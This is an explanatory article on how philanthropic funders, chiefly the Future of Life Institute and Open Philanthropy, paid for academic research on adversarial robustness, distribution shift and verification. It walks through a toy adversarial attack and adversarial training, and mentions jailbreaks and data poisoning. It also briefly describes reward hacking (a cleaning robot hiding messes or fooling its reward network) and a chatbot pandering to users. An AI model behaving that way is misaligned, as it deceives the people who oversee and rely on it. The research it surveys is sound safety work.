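# Safety-motivated philanthropic funding of academic machine-learning robustness research

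## What is adversarial robustness, and how is university research on it paid for?

Adversarial robustness is how reliably a machine-learning model gives correct or acceptable outputs when someone chooses the inputs to make it fail. Interest in it grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that the best image classifiers of the day would mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. University groups do much of the research. Governments and companies fund it, and since 2015 some of the money has come from funders who say they give to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

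The main funder of this kind is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures, its main donor, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff" for it, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose people include the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn, ran the first grant programme of this kind in 2015.

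### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich", although the pictures looked unchanged to the eye.

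Random noise did much less harm than adversarial changes. When the team added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

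To measure robustness, researchers first write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual one for images lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit highly artificial as a description of real attackers. Someone writing malware, for instance, can change the program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage and evades the detector. Carlini and colleagues still defend the small-change version as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

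With a chatbot, the altered input is a prompt, called a jailbreak, that gets an answer the developer meant to prevent. Jailbreaks remain common. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite a competition that collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use. They add that developers' efforts have made attacks take much more work.

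### A worked example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that one can check by hand. Take a model that multiplies four inputs by the weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. For the input x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3) the score is

w·x = 1.0 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0,

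so the answer is "cat". Now let an attacker move each input by at most ε = 0.2. The attacker lowers the inputs that have positive weights and raises those that have negative ones, which gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and a new score of

0.6 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.6.

The answer is now "dog". The score has dropped by 1.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.2 × 8). No attack within the same limit can lower the score further, because moving one input by up to ε changes the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, and this attack lowers the score by that maximum for every input.

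A change of 0.2 is not small on a scale from 0 to 1, but this example has only four inputs. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the largest possible shift in the score is ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays the same. With a thousand inputs, weights of size 2 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can move the score by 20. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.6, because they mostly cancel out.

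Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99%. For deep networks, which are not linear, they used the gradient in place of the weights. They computed which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, then moved every pixel by ε in its direction. This "fast gradient sign method" produced the altered photograph of a panda that Open Philanthropy later used as an illustration.

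The attack works on deep networks, but the explanation behind it may not hold for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity and found the networks markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it is probably best taken as an intuition about how small changes add up.

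### Training against attacks, and proving that they fail

The natural remedy is adversarial training: train the model on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one optimisation problem, on which much later work builds:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

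Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the data distribution from which both come. The model's adjustable parameters are θ, and the loss L rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, which must come from the set S, for example all changes that alter no pixel's value by more than ε. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the data.

The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed change to a given picture that does the most harm for a given model. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters so that even this worst change does little harm on average. In practice, a program takes a batch of training pictures, runs an attack of several small steps on each, and then updates the model on the altered versions. For the four-input model above, the inner problem needs no search because the answer is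 always ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a deep network, the program has to search and may miss the worst case.

Under the strongest attacks they tried, the networks Mądry and colleagues trained this way were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. The researchers could not show that it was, but they had strong circumstantial evidence. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around a picture, it kept ending at about the same loss.

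Attacking a system is a much better way to find its failures than testing it at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. But testing by attack can't prove that a system is robust, because even if every attack so far has failed, a better one may exist. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 defences from leading conferences that later failed against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around the particular defence.

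Verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified for every input in a stated set. In the toy model, if the attacker can move each input by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2, which proves that the answer is "cat" for all of the infinitely many inputs in range.

Deep networks admit no such shortcut. A complete verifier gives a definite yes or no if it has enough time, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed can grow out of reach as networks get larger. Incomplete verifiers settle for a cautious estimate of how far the correct answer stays ahead of its rivals. A positive estimate is a proof. A negative one leaves the question open, since the estimate may simply have been too cautious; *Cascading Robustness Verification*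 (2026) describes the bargain as speed in exchange for looser bounds. Casper and colleagues judge that methods of this mathematical sort are not yet practical for the most advanced AI systems. (They also use the word "verification" more loosely, for any evidence that a system meets its specification.)

### Attackers, unfamiliar data and alignment

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten realistic cases, including a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals and used at another, and a wildlife classifier moved to new cameras. In its satellite-image task, a model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of test images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa.

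Training image classifiers against an attacker mostly does not make them robust to natural distribution shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but not in every case. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training can even make a model rely more on spurious features, which are cues that match the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that resistance to some adversarial changes provably brings resistance to random noise. The two kinds of robustness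 therefore overlap, but a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

Alignment is the broader aim of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or operators intend. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that no definition is universally accepted and counts robustness among alignment's objectives. But a system can be robust without being aligned. For example, a chatbot trained to say what users approve of may learn to pander to them, and it could do so consistently on every input, including hostile or unfamiliar ones.

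Someone worried about alignment might care about both sorts of robustness because good behaviour in ordinary use is worth little if a strange situation or a determined user can make the model misbehave. The link is disputed, partly for reasons given by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. They consider even the small-change problem "largely unsolved" after a decade, and argue that language models have made matters worse because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer or a sensible bound on what an attacker may type. Without those, the loss L and the set S in the formula above have no clear meaning, and it is uncertain how much of the older research applies to language models.

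### How a university laboratory gets its money

A professor who runs a machine-learning group at an American university typically has to raise much of the group's running costs from outside sources. People are usually the largest expense. PhD students need stipends and tuition, and postdoctoral researchers and engineers need salaries. The group also needs computing time, especially for adversarial training. If the attack takes ten steps, each update of the model takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

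All of these are direct costs, which Rice University defines as expenses specific to the aim of one grant or contract. Indirect costs, or overhead, are expenses shared by many projects, such as buildings and administration. Universities recover them by adding a percentage to the direct costs, so a higher rate leaves less of a funder's award for research. For example, a hypothetical award of $110,000 leaves $100,000 for research at an overhead rate of 10%, but $68,750 at a rate of 60%.

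The university's obligations to the funder depend on how it classifies the money. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* distinguishes gifts from sponsored projects, which rest on a formal written agreement, and says the classification affects accounting, overhead and reporting. Gifts carry few conditions, though the donor may direct them to an area of interest, such as scholarships or research support. They usually include no overhead, according to the University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation*.

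A contract is at the other end. University of Findlay's *Professional Services* describes it as the purchase of a specific product or service, with milestones and detailed deliverables. Under such a contract, the researchers need the sponsor's approval to change the scope, and the sponsor can take back money if the work falls short. Research grants fall between the two. According to a comparison table from the University of Illinois, the professor designs the project and the funder supports it, usually with some duty to report on results and spending.

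The paperwork does not always show whether money is a gift or a sponsored project. Both typically follow a request or proposal, according to the University of Utah's *Funding Determination*, so administrators have to look at the terms. *Gift or Grant*, a checklist from the Medical University of South Carolina, treats audits, invoices and rules about unspent money as signs of a sponsored award. A foundation may therefore announce a "grant" that the university books as a gift, and an outsider cannot tell from the announcement alone how tightly the money was tied to a particular piece of research.

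With a fellowship, the funder chooses a student and pays their stipend, and often tuition, usually through the university. The student can work on any topic that the fellowship's terms and a willing adviser allow. If the funder instead gives a grant to a professor, the professor decides whom to hire and for what work, and students paid from the grant may never be named in the public record.

Neither arrangement guarantees more research. A student who wins a fellowship no longer needs a salary from the adviser's grants, so the adviser can spend that money on another student, on computing, or on an unrelated project. The more a source of funding frees other money in this way, the more fungible economists consider it. A gift with few conditions to a laboratory that already has several sponsors is among the most fungible kinds of research funding.

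## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants do for reliability and verification research?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of AI, which Tallinn alone paid for. *Making a Difference*, the institute's 2015 annual report, lists three main results of the meeting. More than 8,600 people signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, the institute drew up a list of research priorities, and Elon Musk promised $10 million for grants.

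The institute invited proposals for a first round of grants, in which it planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money. Nearly 300 applicants requested about $105 million in total. On 1 July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute an extra $1,186,000 because its staff had concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. They had reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy wanted the additional research, but it also cared about the competition, which it regarded as the first formal call for proposals in AI safety. Good academics who felt they had wasted their time applying might not try again.

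The Future of Life Institute has published several totals for its 2015 grants. The $11 million in the title of its *$11M AI safety research program launched* is evidently Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, and about $4 million of that was for later use. The first round had $7.186 million available ($6 million plus $1.186 million), which fits both the "about $7 million" in the announcement and the $7.1 million in the annual report. But the individual awards listed in the annual report add up to only $6,704,830, the one total that can be checked award by award. A later web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same number of recipients. Perhaps some teams never received their full award, since the institute paid most projects in instalments and made the later ones depend on progress, but this is a guess.

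### The reliability and verification projects

Most of the programme had little to do with robustness. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI policy. Other teams studied how machines might learn human values, how to keep people in control of autonomous weapons, or what automation would do to the economy. On a fairly strict reading of the project summaries, eight awards were mainly for reliability or verification. They came to $1,360,394, about a fifth of the money awarded.

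| Principal investigator | Award | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Models that cope with changed conditions and detect when their assumptions fail |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Reasoning about probabilities with guarantees on the accuracy of the result |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Systems that notice situations their designers did not foresee, and act cautiously |
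| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Less laborious safety proofs for AI that controls cars, aircraft and robots |
| Brian Ziebart, Illinois at Chicago | $134,247 | Predictions that become less confident on unfamiliar data |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | $121,642 | Estimates of when an image classifier is likely to be wrong |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford | $100,813 | Machine-checked proofs that AI software does the mathematics it is meant to do |
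| Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne | $98,532 | Software for testing models against attackers |

(A ninth award, of $36,750, also involved formal verification, but for imagined agents that rewrite their own code.)

Only Li and Rubinstein mentioned manipulated inputs in their summaries. Their awards totalled $220,174, or about 3% of the programme. Li cited recent studies of adversarial examples and proposed to estimate how far a new picture lies from the region of data where the network works well, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when its classifier was unsure. Rubinstein's proposal was closer to adversarial robustness as researchers now study it. He planned to treat both evading a trained model and poisoning its training data as optimisation problems, and to turn the method into tools for others to use. Ziebart also called his method "adversarial", but his adversary is a hypothetical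 worst case among all the data sets that match past observations, not someone who tampers with inputs.

The small number isn't very surprising, because the term "adversarial examples" was only about a year old when the call for proposals went out. The competition's terms may also have played a part. Based on reviewers' comments, the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped overhead at 15%. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions, though it had no chance to ask the applicants who withdrew. It thought this was perhaps one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

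### Training for the worst conditions

Liang, whom Open Philanthropy later funded directly, started from the assumption that test conditions resemble training conditions. He wanted to replace it with a weaker one, that test conditions belong to some "safe" family that the designer has stated in advance, and to train the model for the worst member of that family. One way to write this is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q\in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

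where 𝒬 is the family and each Q in it is one possible distribution of data. This has the same shape as the formula for adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues wrote down in 2017. The difference is that the opponent here chooses the general conditions, such as the weather, and cannot alter each picture separately.

Suppose detector A misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog, while detector B misses 6% and 10%. If 95% of the training pictures show clear weather, A misses 3.4% on average and B misses 6.2%, so ordinary training favours A. If the family contains every possible mix of weather, the worst case is constant fog, where A misses 30% and B only 10%, so the new criterion favours B. But if the designer assumes that fog never exceeds a tenth of the data, the worst-case rates are 4.8% for A and 6.4% for B, and the criterion favours A. The guarantee therefore covers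 only the family the designer specifies, and real conditions may fall outside it. For such cases, Liang also planned tests that would run while the system was in use and switch it to a fallback when an assumption failed.

### Spotting an unknown category

Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described his subject as "unknown unknowns", meaning things that a system's designers had not anticipated. His group's example was a survey of freshwater insects. A classifier limited to a fixed list of species will assign an insect of any other species to one on the list, and the scientists will draw wrong conclusions. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) sought a way to flag a chosen share of such "aliens", say 95%. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the method may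 miss its target slightly or occasionally fail, but with known limits on the size of the miss and the chance of failure.

The method assumes a clean dataset containing only known species and an unlabelled dataset in which a known fraction α of the insects are alien, meaning they belong to other species. An off-the-shelf anomaly detector scores each insect by how unusual it looks, and the method flags those that score above a threshold. The difficulty is choosing the threshold without any examples labelled as alien.

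For any threshold u, let F₀(u) be the share of known insects that score at or below it, F_a(u) the share of aliens that do, and F_m(u) the share of the mixed collection. Since the mixture is α parts alien and 1 − α parts known,

$$F_m(u) = (1-\alpha)F_0(u) + \alpha F_a(u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u)-(1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}.$$

If a fifth of the mixed collection is alien, and 90% of the clean insects and 73% of the mixed ones score at or below u, then the fraction of aliens scoring at or below u is F_a(u) = (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.90) / 0.2 = 0.05. An alarm triggered by scores above u would catch 95% of the aliens, but it would also falsely flag 10% of the known insects.

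The method needs a lot of data because it divides by α. If sampling error had turned the 0.73 into 0.74, the estimated share of missed aliens would have doubled to 10%, and such errors matter more when α is smaller. Liu and colleagues proved a formula for how many examples are enough. If a tenth of the mixture is alien, about 315,000 examples in each collection are enough to be 95% sure of falling no more than five percentage points short of the target detection rate. If a hundredth is alien, the number rises to about 35 million.

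Those numbers are very cautious, and the method worked fairly well with far fewer examples. On artificial data, with a target of 98%, it detected 97.9% of aliens when it had 10,000 examples per collection and half the mixture was alien. With 100 examples and 1% aliens, it detected 71%. On six standard data sets, it falsely flagged between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar items. A good estimate of α was important, because the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 33.6 percentage points when the team deliberately overstated α by one percentage point or less.

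The proof also requires future aliens to come from the same stable source as those in the mixed collection. That assumption is reasonable for insects in a stream, but Liu and colleagues point out that it fails in adversarial settings, where no fixed distribution describes an attacker's next move. The result therefore belongs with research on unfamiliar data. The grant's contribution is hard to isolate because the team credits the Future of Life Institute, a government grant and a gift from the Chinese company Huawei together.

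### Proving that the software is right

Aiken's project was called "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems", where "deep" describes the mathematics, not deep learning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, he was concerned that AI software seems to degrade gracefully when it contains mistakes. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet may give an absurd total, but a learning program with a wrong formula often still learns, only less well, and its makers may blame the data.

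Selsam, Liang and Dill built a system to deal with this problem and described it in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). They thank the Future of Life Institute for grant 2016-158712 but don't say who received it. The subject closely fits Aiken's proposal, but Liang is an author and Aiken is not, so the money could have come through either of them.

They used Lean, a proof assistant in which a programmer can write a program, state a theorem about what it should compute, and have the computer check a proof of the theorem. One of their examples concerns the slope of log(1 + eˣ), which is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). A programmer who misremembers the rule might write 1/(1 + eˣ). Both expressions equal 0.5 at x = 0, so a test at that point would pass, but at x = 1 the program returns 0.27 instead of 0.73. To prove the program correct, the programmer would have to show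 that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ) for every x. That is impossible, and the programmer can see from the failed equation what the code should have been.

Selsam and colleagues applied the same procedure to a whole training system, which they named Certigrad. Training relies on gradients, and for models that involve random choices a program can only estimate them from samples. The main theorem about Certigrad states that these estimates are right on average:

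$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{computed gradient}\right] = \nabla_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\right]$$

While proving it, the researchers found two mistakes in a short piece of their own code that stored intermediate results. They then trained the same model on handwritten digits in Certigrad and in TensorFlow, a widely used software library. Both versions learned at the same rate, but Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

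The researchers acknowledge gaps in the theorem. It assumes exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers, and it assumes that an outside library multiplies matrices correctly. A more important limit for robustness is that the theorem covers only the training software, not the behavior of the trained model, so a network trained with flawless gradients could still be fooled by an altered photograph.

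Platzer's project at Carnegie Mellon dealt with the behaviour of machines that move. He had already built a verification tool, KeYmaera, and used it to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. That analysis took a lot of work, which is justified for a system used around the world but not for most others. The grant was meant to reduce the work needed for such proofs when AI makes some of the decisions. A proof of this kind has to cover the program and the physics together. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its computer makes decisions ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before it reacts, and the proof has to allow for this delay at every speed and distance in the model.

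### Open Philanthropy's review of 2017

Open Philanthropy assessed its own grant in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about a year and a half after the projects began. The opinions are mostly those of Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. They named few projects to avoid damaging anyone's reputation based on rough impressions. The institute's staff read the text before publication.

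About eight of the 37 projects were below the cutoff for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that all eight had needed its money, since the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other teams' budgets. Open Philanthropy had also thought in 2015 that some projects would probably have found another sponsor.

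Open Philanthropy was more confident about Amodei's influence on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him, and four of them won grants. It did not say whether those four were among the eight below the line. If its account is right, its money and Amodei's advocacy together made the difference for between eight and twelve projects.

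Dewey judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy, some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway, and about eight from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. University work on reliability falls into neither group, so Open Philanthropy probably rated the eight projects in the table above more highly on average, but readers cannot check this from the review.

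The small budgets surprised the reviewers. Many projects lasted three years and cost about $60,000 a year on average, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student. A professor could hardly run a research programme on that, so the grants must often have supported work that other sponsors were also funding.

As a measure of the grants' output, Open Philanthropy repeated the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. That count includes any workshop in which a grantee took part, and papers whether or not the grant made a difference to them. Both of the papers described above came out after the review. Open Philanthropy specifically mentioned one workshop, on reliable machine learning, held at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, organised it with support from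 the grant. Open Philanthropy thought that the workshop had been good for the field, and disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

Evidence that the grants influenced larger funders was tentative. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had issued a call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who held one of the 2015 grants, had pressed for wording like that of the institute's own call. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter from around the time of the Puerto Rico conference, but did not know whether the grant competition had also played a part. If this account is right, at least some of the credit belongs to the letter, which would have existed without Open Philanthropy's money. The reviewers also suspected a link to a programme on explainable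 AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably added little to the wider benefits of the competition, which would have taken place anyway. Lempel still thought the grant was worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth his time.

The experience also left Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried that researchers would propose safety work in name only and carry on with what they would have done anyway, though it gave no examples. Some of the reliability projects did continue earlier work. Platzer was extending a tool he already had, and Liu and colleagues took their insect survey from a 2010 paper that Dietterich had co-written. Most research builds on earlier work, so neither case shows that the grant made no difference. Dietterich said that the grant would "launch" his work on unknown unknowns.

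## Why did Open Philanthropy fund mainstream machine-learning researchers from 2016 to 2020?

In 2015 Open Philanthropy added money to another organisation's competition. From 2016 it looked for researchers itself, and wanted to include established machine-learning professors and their students. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its former chief executive, set out the case in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged possible causes on their importance, neglect by other funders, and "tractability", meaning whether money could achieve anything. At first he committed more senior staff time than money, because he saw few projects ready for a grant.

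### A one-in-ten chance

The argument from importance rests on the possibility of "transformative AI". A companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defines this roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky estimated, with "moderate robustness", that the chance of its development within 20 years was at least 10%. He was more confident that it was at least 1%.

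Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. A cause with a one-in-ten chance of mattering has to be more than ten times as important, if it does matter, to beat a cause that is certain to matter. Karnofsky believed that AI met this threshold. If the chance is 1%, the factor is a hundred, and it grows further if transformative AI might arrive without a catastrophe or if research done now might not prevent one. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely, since people would take precautions, but that the stakes might still make it a very important risk. He gave no figures for the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that research would prevent one, so the conclusion depends heavily on how large one thinks the stakes are.

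He used "accident" to mean that a capable system might pursue a goal its makers had specified badly, or might fail to detect that its circumstances had changed. Machine-learning researchers call such a change distribution shift, and he believed that many of the most capable systems of the day handled it poorly.

### Why mainstream researchers?

In 2016, a few organisations, most of them connected to effective altruism, were already working on catastrophic risks from AI. Karnofsky saw little overlap between their staff and people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. Mainstream researchers had the technical skills, but their field gave them little incentive to think about these risks. He wanted the field's top researchers to help lead the work on them.

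He also feared that badly chosen grants would backfire. If a funder promoted a research agenda without the support of leading researchers, others might take all risk-focused research less seriously. Alarming press coverage could bring premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. Grants to respected professors would let them help shape the agenda from the start.

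Open Philanthropy continued to fund specialist organisations alongside mainstream researchers. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of highly capable agents, despite strong reservations. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016), the consensus was that MIRI's main line of work would probably not help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That is also the scenario in which deep-learning researchers would be most useful. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, almost four times what the Stanford professor Percy Liang received annually under the grant described below.

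To find out what such researchers thought, Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with people it did not know well, making a particular effort to reach critics. It had held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. He reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected and general support for the plans. This is fairly weak evidence, because the conversations were confidential, most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Some of those who did talk may also have been polite to a possible funder.

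### Four ways the research might pay off

Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been whether the work was tractable. He took most seriously the objection that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would be irrelevant. He came to give this objection less weight because methods would have less time to change if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the case he most wanted to prepare for. His conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that much of the work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

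Karnofsky gave four ways in which near-term research could be useful. Suppose a university group tries to build classifiers that recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond cautiously. Its method might work in transformative AI systems and directly prevent accidents. It might fail there but lead to a method that works. The group might find no usable method but clarify what designers should require of current and future systems when they meet unfamiliar inputs. Even if the research led nowhere, the students who did it might later work on the risks of more advanced systems. He thought it would be difficult to build a community of such researchers without concrete technical problems to work on.

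The fourth benefit explains why the choice of researcher mattered so much. A funder that needs the research itself to succeed should look for the most promising project, but one that mainly wants a larger group of capable people should look for professors who attract and train good students, and can be less strict about what they study. Karnofsky added, however, that the field would grow best if the people in it were doing good and plausibly useful work.

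### How robustness got onto the list

The following month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster, or hide a mess to earn its reward. It should do what people want even when they can seldom check its work, and it should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The fifth problem was distribution shift, where habits learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

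*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented safety problems as practical faults in ordinary machine learning that readers could study without believing in superintelligence. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

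Amodei and colleagues wanted models to perform well often on data that differed from their training data (distribution shift), and to detect when they were performing badly. A speech recogniser may be 90% sure of each word and right 90% of the time on clear recordings, but right only 60% of the time on noisy ones. If its confidence also falls to 60%, that drop can trigger a request for help. The researchers had seen such systems stay highly confident while making mistakes, and proposed fixing this as an experiment.

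One existing remedy is to reweight the training examples so that they resemble the data in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[L(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,L(x,y)\right]$$

If fog appears in 5% of a car's training pictures but 50% of the pictures it takes on the road, each foggy training picture counts ten times as much and each clear one about half as much. The formula assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption without labelled data from the new conditions, so a system that relies on it could fail without warning. They also noted that the estimates become very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart.

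"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave adversarial examples much less space than unfamiliar data, and discussed them under reward hacking. Suppose that a neural network looks through a camera and rewards a robot when the office appears clean. The robot learns to do whatever raises the network's score, so its training can lead it to create scenes that fool the network, even without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one defence, but warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking. They listed deliberate attacks by people under security, as a related problem outside the paper's five main ones. The paper therefore made a direct case for research on unfamiliar data and a narrower one for research on adversarial robustness.

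Robustness was already on Open Philanthropy's agenda. Karnofsky's May post had named large changes in a model's inputs and the verification of deep learning among the relevant technical problems. The paper added a detailed account by working researchers that a funder could show to a professor. In a short post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be "most excited to fund".

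He disclosed there that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. One of the six, Jacob Steinhardt, later became a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave his group $1,111,000 over three years for students to work on robustness, learning human values and other topics. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates the grant to December 2019. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they mean that the agreement between the paper and the grants is not independent evidence that the problems were well chosen. Karnofsky had listed a similar worry in May, that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber", though he did not consider it a fatal objection.

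### Professors, students and workshops at once

By 2017 Daniel Dewey was the programme officer in charge of this area. His talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) used the altered picture of a panda as a simple case of misalignment. The network's makers wanted it to classify pictures as a person would, and it did not. Dewey said that this kind of fragility was only part of the problem. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that go wrong without any tampering.

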